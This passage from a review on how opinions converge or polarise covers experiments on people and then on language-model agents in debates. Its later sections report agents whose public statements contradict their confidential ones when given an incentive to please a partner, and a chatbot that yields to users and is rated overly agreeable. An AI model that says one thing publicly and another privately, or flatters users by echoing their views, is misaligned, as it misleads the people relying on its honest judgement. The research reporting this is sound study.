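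The distance account predicts that people will move away from an opinion far from their own as soon as they hear it. Takács, Flache and Mäs (2016) tested this in two experiments at the University of Groningen, reported in *Discrepancy and Disliking Do Not Induce Negative Opinion Shifts*. Participants gave their opinions on a scale from 0 to 100 about issues with no objectively correct answer.

In the first experiment, 89 sociology students gave their opinions on 31 issues. They then saw one other person's opinion on one of these issues and gave their own again. Each student did this seven to nine times, with a new person and a new issue each time, which produced 617 cases. The further away the other opinion was, the more people moved towards it. On the curve that Takács and colleagues fitted to the data, someone 20 points away moved 2 points closer, someone 40 points away moved 8, and someone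 80 points away moved 17. Under Jager and Amblard's rule, the person 80 points away would have moved in the opposite direction, unless their threshold for repulsion was extremely high. Students who agreed exactly with the other person moved away by about 4 points on average, but for them any change counts as moving away.

The second experiment was closer to a conversation between Ann and Ben. It paired 100 students by computer, in real time, for a series of short meetings, with 850 cases in total. The partners saw each other's opinions and gave their own again, then exchanged persuasive messages and gave their opinions a third time. In about half of the meetings, the researchers also tried to make the partners dislike each other. Beforehand, the two played a Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which each player can gain by betraying the other. Each also chose whether to send a glowing message or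 a stigmatising one. A student then found out whether their partner had betrayed or insulted them, or studied a different subject.

| | Moved towards partner | Did not move | Moved away |
|---|---|---|---|
| After seeing the opinion, ordinary meeting | 35% | 58% | 7% |
| After seeing the opinion, "disliking" meeting | 33% | 58% | 9% |
| After the messages too, ordinary meeting | 54% | 38% | 8% |
| After the messages too, "disliking" meeting | 54% | 37% | 9% |

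The attempt to create dislike only partly succeeded. Students rated their partners' likeability at 57 out of 100 in these meetings and 60 in the ordinary ones, so the experiment is weak evidence of how people respond to somebody they can't stand. It is a better test of how people respond to differences in opinion, because the gaps between partners varied widely. Liking fell as the gap grew, dropping below the midpoint of the scale at the largest gaps. Even so, people's opinions on average moved towards those of the partners they disagreed with most.

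The results also count against bounded confidence, under which people would be most likely to keep their opinion when it was far from the other person's. Instead, about 75% kept their opinion when the gap was smallest, and about 51% did when it was medium or large, with no difference between those two.

Takács and colleagues deliberately left out anything that would make participants see each other as members of rival groups. The participants were anonymous students who could assume that their partners attended the same university. The experiment therefore can't rule out the view of some psychologists that rivalry between groups is what makes people move away from each other's opinions. It does count against the simpler claim, built into Jager and Amblard's model, that a large difference of opinion is enough to push people further apart.

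### Mixed evidence about the death penalty

The best-known evidence that people polarise is the death penalty experiment in *Biased Assimilation and Attitude Polarization* (Lord, Ross and Lepper, 1979). Dandekar and colleagues built their model to reproduce its results, and Jern and colleagues argued that those results might be consistent with Bayes' rule. Lord, Ross and Lepper recruited 48 undergraduates with strong and consistent views from a class survey of 151 people at Stanford. Half supported the death penalty and half opposed it.

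Each student read about two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and the other suggesting that it does not. For each study, they first saw a card with the result, then a fuller account of the method with criticisms and replies. After each step they rated how much their opinion had changed, on a scale from −8 to 8.

After seeing only a study's results, opponents of the death penalty moved 0.4 points towards it when the study found that it worked, and supporters moved 0.7 points against it when the study found that it did not. These shifts reversed once participants read how each study was done and criticised. Opponents then reported being 0.9 points further against the death penalty after the favourable study, and supporters reported being 0.7 points more in favour after the unfavourable one. By the end, supporters reported an overall move of 1.5 points in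 favour and opponents a move of 1.7 points against. Each group also thought that the study supporting its own view was better conducted.

This looks like biased assimilation rather than repulsion. The students found fault with an unwelcome result when they had the material to do so, but they did not recoil from the result itself.

The main weakness is that students judged how much their own opinions had changed. A supporter of the death penalty who is asked how her opinion has shifted may give a positive number only because her opinion is positive. Miller, McHoskey and colleagues (1993) found polarisation on the death penalty in people's reported changes. But Guess and Coppock (2020), in *Does Counter-Attitudinal Information Cause Backlash?*, note that no replication has found it by comparing people's opinions before and after.

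A smaller number of individuals may still polarise without affecting the average. Kuhn and Lao (1996), in *Effects of Evidence on Attitudes*, concluded that mixed evidence occasionally moves people from a moderate position to a more extreme one. They distinguish this from a neutral person taking a side, which they call "articulating a position". The distinction matters when public events seem to drive people apart. Freeborn, Alikhani and Sicilia (2026), in *Change My View?*, cite polls from before and after the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and the Supreme Court nominee Brett Kavanaugh gave conflicting testimony. The share of people who were unsure whom to believe fell from 42% to 22%, while belief in Ford rose from 32% to 45% and belief in Kavanaugh from 26% to 33%. Totals like these mainly show undecided people choosing sides, not whether anybody who had already chosen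 became surer.

A second weakness of the 1979 experiment is that everybody read the same mixed evidence, so there was no comparison group. Guess and Coppock repeated it online with 686 people, whom they randomly assigned to six combinations of studies. In one combination, 118 people read one study on each side, as in 1979. Supporters of the death penalty reported that their views had moved 2.6 points in favour, and opponents reported moving 3.1 points against, so the original result replicated.

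The result changed when the researchers compared the randomly assigned groups, using opinions measured on a seven-point scale. According to the corrected figures in *Errata On Guess and Coppock (2020)*, each study that found no deterrent effect lowered support for the death penalty by 0.33 points among supporters and 0.04 among opponents. Each study that found a deterrent effect raised support by 0.02 points among supporters and 0.07 among opponents. Only the first effect is clearly different from zero, but all four are in the direction of the evidence.

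People with strong views also responded to the evidence. Each unfavourable study lowered belief in deterrence by 0.31 points among people with the most extreme initial attitudes and by 0.24 points among the rest.

An experiment on the minimum wage, with 1,169 participants, gave similar results. Videos arguing for an increase raised support by 0.77 points among people who had opposed one and by 0.35 points among people who had favoured one. Videos arguing against an increase lowered support by 0.48 points among those in favour and had no clear effect on opponents. In a third experiment, on gun control, the only hint of backlash was among people who thought the issue unimportant, and it disappeared when the researchers allowed for the number of comparisons.

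People judge evidence in a biased way, but their opinions do not usually move away from it. They can think badly of a study and still be slightly persuaded by it. In Dandekar and colleagues' model, this would be a bias between 0 and 1, at which evenly mixed evidence still draws an agent towards the middle.

### A month of messages from the other side

The strongest evidence that hearing opposing views can make people more extreme comes from a field experiment on Twitter. Bail, Argyle and colleagues (2018), in *Exposure to opposing views on social media can increase political polarization*, surveyed 901 Democrats and 751 Republicans who used Twitter at least three times a week. They offered some people in each group, chosen at random, $11 to follow an automated account for a month, without saying what it would post. The account retweeted 24 messages a day from politicians, commentators, media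 organisations and campaign groups on the opposing political side.

Participants rated their agreement with ten policy statements before and after, which placed them on a seven-point scale from liberal to conservative. Republicans who received the offer became 0.12 points more conservative than those who did not, about a tenth of a standard deviation. Democrats became 0.02 points more liberal, which is indistinguishable from no change.

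Bail and colleagues also estimated the effect on people who followed the account and read its messages. For Republicans, this was 0.19 points among those who followed it, 0.31 among those who could answer some questions about its content, and 0.60 among the 53 who answered all of them. The increase comes mostly from the method, so it is weak evidence that more exposure causes more movement. They assumed that the offer had no effect on anybody who did not comply, and so attributed the whole 0.12-point effect to those who did. The estimated effect per person therefore grows as fewer people count as complying.

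Bail and colleagues could not identify the mechanism behind the result. Republicans may have distrusted the people whose messages they saw and treated those messages as evidence for the opposite, as in Laputa. The distance between their views and those in the messages could also explain the result, because politicians and commentators hold more extreme views than most voters. The experiment also could not rule out that Republicans were reacting to seeing more politics of any kind, or to seeing more women and members of ethnic minorities.

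Unlike Takács and colleagues' students, these participants faced recognisable political opponents for a month. However, this was not a conversation, because the accounts they followed never received their opinions or updated on them.

Some earlier experiments found that correcting a false belief, such as that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction before the 2003 invasion, could strengthen it. Bail and colleagues note that two later studies failed to replicate this. The effect on Republicans may therefore depend on something that short survey experiments leave out, such as prolonged exposure or hostile messages, or it may also fail to replicate.

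### Liking the other side without agreeing with it

*The promise and pitfalls of cross-partisan conversations for reducing affective polarization* (Santoro and Broockman, 2022) studied video conversations between strangers who supported opposite American parties. It measured both their warmth towards supporters of the other party and their opinions about policy.

In the first study, 478 people talked for about 12 minutes about what their perfect day would be like. Everybody spoke to a supporter of the other party, but only some participants knew it. Those who knew rated the other party's voters 9 degrees warmer on a thermometer-style scale than the others did, a difference of 0.34 standard deviations. The researchers estimated that this was enough to reverse two decades of growing dislike. Three months later the effect had gone. Even immediately after the conversation, participants were no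 closer to the other party's views on policy.

The second study, with 338 participants, added two conversations about politics. In one, the partners explained what they liked about their own party, and in the other, what they disliked about their partner's. The conversation about a perfect day again increased warmth, by 0.41 standard deviations. Neither political conversation had a clear effect on warmth, although people who discussed their own party's strengths felt much less listened to.

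People who discussed the flaws of each other's parties moved slightly closer on policy, by 0.17 standard deviations, whereas the accounts of divergence predict that opponents' opinions move apart when they state their disagreements. The shift was not statistically significant after the researchers corrected for the number of outcomes they tested, so the safest conclusion is that one conversation about politics moved opinions very little in either direction.

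These measures capture warmth rather than trust, so they do not directly test the distrust account. In the Groningen experiment, students liked their partners less when they disagreed more, but they did not reject their partners' opinions. A change in how much two people like each other is therefore poor evidence of whether their opinions are converging or diverging.

### Marking down a surprising speaker

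The distrust account holds only if people trust a speaker less when he says something they think is unlikely, and treat a distrusted speaker's statements as evidence for the opposite. Collins, Hahn, Olsson and colleagues (2018) tested both conditions in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*.

Participants read short texts in which somebody makes a claim. In one, Michael says that valium is among the best remedies for a severe cough. Some participants read that Michael is a clinical nurse specialist, and others that he is a drug addict. Other participants read a version in which he recommends drinking plenty of fluids, as most people would expect.

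One group of 99 people rated how convincing the claim was from 0 to 10, first without a speaker and then with one. Another group of 131 people rated the speaker's reliability, first without the claim and then with it. The researchers then repeated both experiments online with 79 new people in each. The table shows the average changes in the ratings:

| | First experiments | Repeats |
|---|---|---|
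| Belief in a claim after learning that a reliable person made it | +1.84 | +2.23 |
| Belief in a claim after learning that an unreliable person made it | −0.72 | −1.73 |
| Trust in a speaker after an expected claim | +0.45 | +0.51 |
| Trust in a speaker after an unexpected claim | −1.12 | −0.20 |

All four changes were clear in the first experiments, but in the repeats the last was too small and uncertain to show whether there was an effect. People therefore reliably reward a speaker who says what they expect, but the evidence that they penalise one who surprises them is less consistent.

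The second row matters most for polarisation. If people treated an unreliable speaker as no more informative than a coin flip, as in Henderson and Gebharter's model, learning that a drug addict had made a claim should have left their belief in it unchanged. Their belief fell instead, which Collins and colleagues take as support for Laputa's stronger kind of distrust.

Belief in the claim may have fallen for a more mundane reason. Participants first rated the claim without knowing who had made it, and they may have given it some credit because they assumed the speaker was an ordinary, reasonably informed person. Learning that he was unreliable would remove this credit, so their belief would fall even if they didn't treat his statement as evidence for the opposite. To tell these explanations apart, researchers would have to measure what people think of the claim before anybody makes it.

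A final experiment, with 416 people, tested whether a surprising claim affects how convincing people find the speaker's next one. Participants read that a speaker had made either an expected or an unexpected claim, then rated a new claim by the same speaker on a different subject. Nobody asked them how reliable the speaker was. They found the new claim 0.64 points less convincing, on the same scale from 0 to 10, when the first had been unexpected. This carry-over drives divergence in both Laputa and Martins's model. However, the experiment stopped after two claims, and the speaker never heard what the participant thought.

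### Arguments that change minds

Freeborn and colleagues studied 3,051 posts and about 293,000 comments from Change My View, a section of Reddit where people state an opinion and invite others to argue against it. Posters award a badge called a delta to replies that change their minds. The researchers used language models to label the strategies in the replies, then estimated which strategies were associated with receiving a delta.

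Conceding a point had the largest positive association (regression coefficient 0.86), followed by building empathy (0.39). Changing the subject (−0.48) and challenging the poster's assumptions (−0.37) had negative associations. Using logic and evidence had a slightly negative association (−0.16), although the researchers warn that this label may include replies that merely mention evidence.

Freeborn and colleagues suggest that a direct attack on Ann's reasoning draws on the background beliefs on which she and Ben differ most, so that evidence divides them, while a concession first establishes common ground. This would fit the distrust account, because when Ben concedes a point he agrees with Ann, and in Martins's model agreement raises her trust in him as long as she leans towards her own view.

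The data cannot show that Ben's concession caused Ann to change her view. He may concede more readily when she already seems open to persuasion. A missing delta also doesn't distinguish a poster whose view stayed the same from one who became more extreme. People who post on Change My View have asked for disagreement, so they are probably easier to persuade than most.

### Many rounds between the same two people

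None of these experiments follows the same two people through a long exchange while measuring both how sure they are and how much they trust each other. The Groningen pairs came closest, but each meeting had only two steps, and the researchers measured liking instead of trust. Brandts and colleagues had groups exchange estimates of a number for sixteen rounds, but the group members were not defending opposite answers to a question. Collins and colleagues measured belief and trust in different people, so they could not see whether belief or trust changed more.

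The number of rounds in an experiment matters because two of the accounts predict that a pair will converge at first. In Martins's model, the pair who were both surer of their own opinions than trusting of each other moved closer in the first round, and ended up further apart than they began only after the third. The double-counting pair also seemed to compromise for two rounds. An experiment that stopped after two rounds would therefore show convergence in both cases, even if the models were right.

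In the experiment by Takács and colleagues, the second step changed opinions in the same direction as the first, but less. They concluded that a longer interaction is not qualitatively different from a short one. Two steps are too few to support that conclusion for the distrust and double-counting accounts. The results are much stronger evidence against the distance account, which predicts repulsion from the first message.

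In a more direct test, pairs would exchange opinions for ten or more rounds about a claim with a known answer, such as whether one city is larger than another. After each round, each person would give the probability that the claim is true and the probability that their partner will be right about the next unrelated question. The experimenters could set initial trust by showing each person their partner's record on earlier questions. If Martins's model is roughly right, pairs who are surer of their own answers than of their partners should move further apart, while those who trust their partners more should end up on the same side.

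Such an experiment would also need a comparison group that states its opinions repeatedly without hearing any reply. Brauer (1995) found that repeating an opinion makes people's attitudes more extreme, and that the effect is stronger in groups whose members use each other's arguments. This partly fits the double-counting account, but it also means Ann might become more confident from saying "yes" ten times, whatever Ben says in between.

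## What experiments on language models show

Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, make it easy to run the long, repeated exchanges that the experiments on people lack. A researcher can give two copies of a model opposite opinions, let them talk for twenty rounds, and ask each copy for its opinion after every round without adding the question to the conversation.

Early results suggested that such agents polarise easily. Ohagi (2024), in *Polarization of Autonomous Generative AI Agents Under Echo Chambers*, ran groups of 100 agents on GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, models that OpenAI released in 2022 and 2023. The agents discussed whether AI should have human rights, and started spread evenly over five positions from "must" to "must not". In each of ten turns, every agent read the opinions of five others and gave its own again. In the more closed groups, agents heard mostly from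 others who shared their leaning and held it more strongly. An agent leaning slightly against the idea was about 15 times as likely to hear from any given agent at its own extreme as from one at the opposite extreme, compared with about 3 times in the more open groups. The table gives the average result of three trials in English:

| | More open groups | More closed groups |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | All 100 at "better not" | 69 at "better not", 31 at "better to" |
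| GPT-4 | 99 at "must not", 1 at "better not" | 55 at "must not", 45 at "must" |

Ohagi also estimated that, on a scale from −2 to 2, a GPT-4 agent's new opinion was roughly 0.72 times its old one plus 0.53 times the average of those it had heard. These weights add up to 1.25, more than the 1 of an ordinary average, so agents who agree push each other towards the extremes, as they do when they double count. If two agents with these weights heard only each other, the gap between them would shrink by about 80% each round while their average moved 25% further from neutral, so they would end at the same extreme. The closed groups split because agents on each side heard mainly from their own side.

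However, the result was not very stable. When GPT-4 agents discussed in English whether a master's graduate should take a doctorate, they split in both kinds of group, but when they discussed it in Japanese, they all ended up neutral.

### How strongly one opinion pulls on another

Most later experiments found that agents tended towards agreement. Cau and Pansanella (2025), in *Selective agreement, not sycophancy*, report that groups of agents consistently converged over many rounds of debate. The agents more readily accepted opinions that favoured the statement under discussion, and logical fallacies often swayed them. They did not agree with everything, but unlike agents in bounded confidence models, they did not ignore distant opinions.

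An earlier version of this work, *Language-Driven Opinion Dynamics in Agent-Based Simulations with LLMs* (2025), reproduces the prompts, which told the agent trying to persuade the other to avoid arguments it had already used. This instruction is close to Olsson's assumption in Laputa that every message carries a new argument. *Diverse Minds, Divided Networks?* (2026) points out that agreement may have been easier because the agents were all alike and any of them could meet any other.

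Yang (2026), in *When Is Emergent Consensus Real?*, measured the pull directly. Yang gave a model an opinion on a scale from 0 to 100, showed it another agent's opinion, and recorded its new one. Yang then varied the other agent's opinion. If the model's answer rises by 2 points whenever the other opinion rises by 10, the pull is 0.2. It plays the same role as Ann's weight on Ben in the averaging model. Yang tested five leading models of mid-2026, with twenty repetitions each:

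| Model | Pull | Where a pair starting at 70 and 30 would settle |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 0.43 | 58 and 42 |
| Qwen 3.7 Max | 0.28 | 61 and 39 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.25 | 62 and 38 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.18 | 64 and 36 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.15 | 65 and 35 |

The last column assumes that both agents stay attached to their first opinions, as in the Friedkin–Johnsen model. If each were attached only to its latest opinion, any of these pulls would eventually bring them to agreement.

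All five models either moved towards the other agent's opinion or kept their own, even when a model with a strong opinion faced a hostile neighbour. Yang also simulated two communities with opposed opinions. With ordinary prompts, the gap between the communities shrank to between 38% and 55% of its original size. It failed to shrink only when the prompts told agents to show confirmation bias, which left it at 102% to 109%.

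The size of the pull depends on how the other agent presents its opinion. The pull on GPT-5.5 rose from 0.18 to 0.35 when the neighbour gave an argument instead of a number, while the pull on DeepSeek fell from 0.43 to 0.27. In written discussions among six agents, groups of Claude and GPT-5.5 finished within about 5 points of each other, although these two models had the weakest pull in the number test. Groups of DeepSeek, Gemini and Qwen stayed 59 to 76 points apart. A model that barely reacts to one number can still yield to a group that argues, so Yang's pair figures are not a general measure of how open-minded a model is.

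### The model's own opinion

Agents that start from opposite opinions are usually copies of one model, which tends to have its own opinion. In *Disentangling Interaction and Bias Effects in Opinion Dynamics of Large Language Models*, Brockers, Ehrlich and Priesemann (2025) separated the effect of that opinion from the effect of the conversation. They paired agents on six models, gave each agent an opinion between −2 and 2 on one of twelve statements, and let them argue for five rounds. They ran 25 discussions for each combination of statement and starting opinions. The gap between the two agents' opinions shrank on every model except Grok 4.1 Fast, where it stayed about the same.

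Brockers and colleagues then fitted a formula in which four forces move an agent's opinion at once: the partner's opinion, the model's default opinion on the subject (the "topic bias"), a tendency to agree with whatever statement the question contains, and a tendency to defer to whoever spoke first. In most models the topic bias was the strongest force and the partner's opinion was the second strongest.

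Some made-up numbers show what this does to a pair. Suppose the model's default is 90%, and in each round an agent moves a fifth of the way to its partner and three tenths of the way to the default. Ann starts at 70% and Ben at 30%. They go to 68% and 56%, then 72% and 69%, then 77% and 76%, and eventually both reach 90%. Averaging alone could not take them that far. (Brockers and colleagues found that all the forces fade after a round or two, so a real pair would probably stop earlier.)

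This pair would be easy to mistake for one that double counts, since both seem to compromise before heading for one extreme. Changing the starting opinions would tell them apart. A pair that double counts ends on the side of whichever agent started out surer, but if the model's default determines the outcome, the pair ends in the same place wherever it starts.

Yang ran this test with groups. When asked how much of the Earth's surface is water, groups of Qwen agents ended near 71% whether they started around 15% or 90%, while DeepSeek and Gemini groups ended close to their own starting averages. The four models that Yang tested on four debatable issues, including remote work and nuclear power, all ended within about 1.5 points of what averaging predicts. Claude and GPT-5.5 groups ended about 46 points lower than averaging predicts on whether the Earth is flat.

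A model's default opinions can also matter on debatable issues. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, connected 20 copies of Gemini 2.0 Flash in networks and had them discuss subjects such as Bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Disagreement shrank at about the speed that the averaging model predicts from the shape of the network. But the final opinion depended little on the starting ones. The averaging model correctly predicted whether agents would end up for, against or neutral in 32% of cases, no better than guessing. Groups drifted against Bitcoin and in favour of veganism, even when most agents had started on the other side.

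### Agents with firm instructions

Researchers can try to overcome the default by giving agents a stronger character. In *Measuring Model-Specific Alignment Drift in LLM-Based Opinion Dynamics*, Djurdjevac Conrad, Pokutta and Schütte (2026) gave five agents personas strongly in favour of subsidies for electric cars, such as a climate scientist who considers them a moral necessity, and five agents personas strongly against. The agents discussed the subject for 20 rounds. After each round they answered the same six questions, and their answers placed them on a scale from −1 to 1. In a control condition, the agents answered the questions for 20 rounds but saw only their own earlier opinions.

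The spread in the table is the standard deviation of the ten opinions. It is 0 if they all agree and 1 if half are at each end of the scale.

| Model | Spread without discussion | Spread after discussion | Agents still on their assigned side after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 0.85 | 0.75 | 100% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 0.67 | 0.71 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.59 | 0.50 | 97% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.58 | 0.39 | 90% |
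| Claude Opus 5 | 0.41 | 0.18 | 60% |

Without discussion, every agent stayed on its side. With discussion, the outcome depended on the model. The Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol groups mostly came to agree, the Claude Sonnet 5 group still disagreed in part, and the GPT-4.1 and Gemini 3.7 Flash groups stayed split into two camps.

GPT-4.1 agents polarised less when they talked to each other than when they did not. Supporters of subsidies moved from 0.67 to 0.91 during the discussion, but the agents ended up even further apart when they heard nothing. With milder personas, the spread of opinions grew from 0.47 to 0.60 when the agents only answered the questions, and fell to 0.34 when they talked. The increase without discussion resembles Brauer's finding that people become more extreme by repeating their own opinion.

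In one condition, the researchers gave GPT-4.1 agents labels that tied them to a side, described each group's position, and made members of an agent's own group more influential. The spread of opinions grew from 0.47 to 0.58 as the agents talked, and the researchers describe the model as polarising outright. No other model polarised under these conditions. An instruction to give more weight to agreeable messages polarised none of the models, and groups that started neutral all stayed together. Each combination was run only three to five times, but the models ranked similarly on a second subject, the four-day week.

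### Do agents ever recoil?

Two simulations contradict Yang's finding that models do not move away from an opposing opinion. *Polarization Dynamics under Algorithmic Recommendations in LLM-based Online Social Networks* (Safarpoor Dehkordi, Nasim and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated social network in which agents read each other's posts and chose one of 11 labels for their new position. After a post from the other side, agents moved further towards their own side in 27% of cases on a DeepSeek model, 31% on GPT-4.1 mini and 40% on GPT-4o mini. By comparison, 7% to 9% of the students in the Groningen experiment moved away from their partners.

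*A Large Language Model-Driven Agent-Based Modeling Framework with Multi-Round Communication* (2026) reports that, in simulated discussions of vaccines, small disagreements drew agents together but disagreements beyond a certain size made them resist, much as Jager and Amblard's model predicts. Giving agents more varied ways of communicating reduced repulsion to 29.6%.

The difference in methods probably explains some of the conflict between these findings. Yang's test used only an opinion on a scale. Safarpoor Dehkordi and colleagues used written posts, and their prompts told each agent how stubborn it was. An agent told that it strongly resists changing its mind may express this by choosing a firmer label. Their agents also had no memory of earlier exchanges, and two of their models were small and fairly old.

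Some of these movements may not be reactions to the other agent. GPT-4.1 agents became more extreme just from answering questions repeatedly, and GPT-4.1 mini might do the same. Outward movement is evidence of repulsion only if it happens more often than it would after a neutral message, so a share of 27% to 40% is hard to interpret without that comparison.

### Two models in a debate

When two different models debate, each brings its own tendencies. In *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations*, Ko and Geiping (2026) ran 20-turn debates on 20 controversial topics between pairs drawn from seven models, with one side supporting a statement and the other opposing it. They first had each model debate a copy of itself, and found that its replies drifted towards an end state typical of that model, whatever the topic. Claude Haiku 4.5, for example, often ended up commenting on the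 conversation itself.

The researchers then measured how far each model moved from its own end state towards its partner's, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (all the way). Claude Haiku moved least, at 0.27 on average, and GPT-4.1 nano moved most, at 0.67. Claude Haiku's partners began to comment on the conversation too. On average, the final replies of two different models were 24% closer together than if each had talked to its own copy.

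These figures compare the wording and content of replies, so they mainly describe style. Ko and Geiping measured opinions separately, with a questionnaire after each turn. Gemini, GPT and Qwen models generally moved towards neutral whichever side they had to argue, and some GPT models that had to oppose a statement came to support it. Grok stayed strongly supportive throughout, even as its replies came to resemble its partner's, so two models can sound more alike without agreeing.

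Models can express more or less agreement with each other without changing their answers. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), groups of two or three models discussed 50 political and social questions with fixed answer options. Each model first chose its own answer, and was then told at each turn to be friendly, neutral or hostile. In friendly turns, 71% to 96% of replies expressed strong agreement with the previous speaker, compared with 10% to 19% in hostile turns. Yet the models' final answers matched their first ones in 92% to 97% of cases.

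This experiment and the one on electric cars both used GPT-5.6 Sol, but some of its agents changed sides in the electric car experiment. The most likely explanation for the difference is that Qian's models defended answers they had chosen themselves, so they had no assigned role to drift away from.

Qian also found that two models gave their chosen options probabilities close to 100%, which hardly changed after a partner objected. However, in 46 of 55 cases, one of the models, Qwen3.8-27B, lowered its rating of its own earlier argument from "completely agree" to "mostly agree" after an objection. Recording only the models' answers would miss this change.

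Agents can also say different things to each other than they say in private. Ghaffarizadeh, Mohaddes and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Agents Say When No One Is Watching*, ran 750 discussions on ten models, each discussion between two copies of the same model. The copies played people with different interests, such as a senior and a junior researcher deciding whether to submit a paper. At every turn, each agent gave a public statement and a confidential one that its partner never saw.

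In ordinary conditions, an agent's public and confidential statements took different sides about 3% of the time. When the prompt gave one agent a reason to keep its partner happy, such as a grant that depended on the partner, this rose to about 40% for that agent. The rate was about 91% for Gemini 3.1 Pro and 9% for Claude Opus 4.6. The confidential statement is not necessarily what the model "really" thinks, as the researchers stress, but a transcript of only the public statements could show Ben adopting Ann's view when he would deny it confidentially a moment later.

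In one of these discussions, two copies of Gemini 3.1 Pro became more and more emotional while neither changed its position. This is a single run, but it illustrates the difference between polarised opinions and the animosity that Kopecky calls affective polarisation.

### Both sides growing surer

The clearest case of two language models moving apart is in their estimates of who will win a debate. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win*, Prasad and Nguyen (2025) held 60 three-round debates between pairs drawn from ten models. After each of its speeches, a model privately gave the probability that it would win. Average confidence rose from 72.9% after the first speech to 77.7% after the second and 83.3% after the third.

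Only one side can win, so each side's confidence in winning can be read as an opinion about whether the proposing side will win. Read this way, the average proposer's belief that the proposing side will win rose from 73% to 83%, and the average opponent's fell from 27% to 17%. They polarised over three rounds while reading each other's arguments. In 61.7% of the debates, both sides ended at least 75% sure of winning.

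Differences in ability cannot explain the rise in confidence. When models debated copies of themselves, their confidence still rose from 64.1% to 75.2%. When Prasad and Nguyen also told them that their chance of winning was exactly 50%, their confidence started at 50% and rose to 57.1%. A Bayesian agent could not expect its own confidence to rise in this way.

The design of the debates may have contributed. A model gave its probability just after writing its own speech and before seeing its opponent's speech from the same round, so its newest evidence was always a case for its own side. An ideal reasoner would allow for the missing reply, but a reasoner who double counted by treating its own speech as fresh evidence would become surer every round, even without distrusting its opponent.

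Confidence in winning a debate is also different from confidence in the claim being debated. A lawyer can become more confident of winning a case without changing her mind about the defendant. The models did not choose their sides, and Prasad and Nguyen did not measure whether the models came to believe the positions they argued for.

### Giving a model reasons for distrust

Unlike these experiments, *Emergent Discrimination and Polarization in Multi-Agent Systems* controlled how much one agent trusted another. It used a single model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to test the rule in which opinion and trust change each other.

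In the test of opinions, the model played an analyst working on invented historical records. For example, it had to judge which of two canal locks had opened earlier, using six records that pointed one way or the other. It then read that a colleague favoured one of the locks and had answered 0, 4, 10, 16 or 20 of the last 20 such questions correctly. To measure the effect of the colleague's statement, the researchers added records for the opposite answer until the model changed its mind, both with and without the statement. If the model needed two more records with the statement than without it, the statement had the same effect as two records.

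The researchers made 550 such measurements, and the model's opinion moved in the predicted direction in 94.7% of them. The cases most relevant to Ann and Ben are the 220 in which the colleague had been right 0 or 4 times out of 20. The rule predicts that the model will move away from whatever such a colleague says, and the distrust account depends on this reversal. The predictions failed about 29 times in total, so even if every failure was among these 220 cases, the model moved away from the distrusted colleague in at least about 87% of them.

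The test of trust used open questions, such as whether difficulty is a necessary part of a good education. The model read its own opinion, which the prompt described as firm or tentative, and up to five earlier statements by another agent. It gave the probability that this agent's judgement was sound, read one more statement that strongly agreed or disagreed with its opinion, and gave the probability again. As predicted, trust rose after agreement and fell after disagreement in 86.0% of the 712 cases where it changed. Collins and colleagues found that unwelcome claims had a much less consistent effect among people.

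These results are consistent with Yang's finding that models never moved away from a neighbour's opinion. Yang's models had no information about the neighbour's track record, and an agent should move away only if it has reason to think its neighbour is usually wrong. Martins's model also predicts that a listener who starts out trusting will not move away at first.

It is less clear that models start out trusting in any ordinary sense, because they may give some weight to any number they see, whatever its source. When Yang replaced the neighbour's opinion with a number that came from nobody, the pull was almost the same, at 0.50 instead of 0.47 for DeepSeek and 0.09 instead of 0.11 for Claude.

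In Martins's model, disagreement also has to lower trust, and the lower trust has to affect how the listener takes the next statement. GPT-5.6 Luna showed both effects, but in separate experiments with different tasks and a new prompt each time. The prompt in the opinion test gave the colleague's record, so it did not tell the model to judge him by whether he agreed. In Yang's communities, where agents had no records and exchanged opinions repeatedly, disagreement did not build up enough distrust to push them apart. Two language models might still polarise as Martins describes if they began with a low enough opinion of each other, but these experiments do not show a pair doing so unprompted.

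### A person and a chatbot

When one of the two agents is a person, the language model's opinion shifts more than the person's. In *Beyond One-Way Influence*, Jiang, Guo and colleagues recruited 266 American adults and asked each for their opinion on one of 50 controversial topics. Some then debated the topic for at least ten minutes with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue against them. For some of these debates, GPT-4o also had personal information about the participant, such as their age, occupation and earlier answers. A control group read a written statement against their view and could search the web.

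The table gives the average change in opinion on a five-point scale, whichever direction it went:

| | Person | Chatbot |
|---|---|---|
| Reading a statement | 0.75 | – |
| Debating the standard chatbot | 0.87 | 1.19 |
| Debating the chatbot with personal information | 0.93 | 1.48 |

People who debated the chatbot changed their opinions barely more than those who read a statement, and the difference was not statistically significant. The gap between the person's opinion and the standard chatbot's shrank from 3.46 points to 1.71. Across both versions of the chatbot, the gap narrowed without the two opinions crossing in 133 of 166 conversations, and in 89 of these the chatbot changed its opinion more than the person did. The gap stayed the same or grew in 25 conversations.

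The pair resembles the averaging pair in which only Ann is attached to her first opinion and Ben moves to hers. GPT-4o had no such attachment, because its opening position came only from an instruction to disagree. On average it moved towards neutral without changing sides, much like the Claude Opus 5 agents with assigned personas. Because GPT-4o's position was assigned, the experiment does not show how a chatbot would behave when defending an answer it had reached itself.

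A chatbot's agreement can still mislead the person. If Ann argues with a chatbot for ten minutes and it comes round to her view, she may feel that an independent judge has confirmed it. But the chatbot moved because of what she told it, so treating its agreement as new evidence would count her own arguments twice. In Jiang and colleagues' study, at least half the participants rated the chatbot 5 or higher out of 9 for being overly agreeable, so some had grounds for caution. Stories from a participant's own life were the messages most likely to be followed by a change of position, both in the person and in the chatbot.

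## From pairs to groups and networks

Ann and Ben usually talk to other people too. Those people can keep them from agreeing when they would have agreed on their own, or lead them to agree when they otherwise wouldn't have.

### Neighbours who hold each other in place

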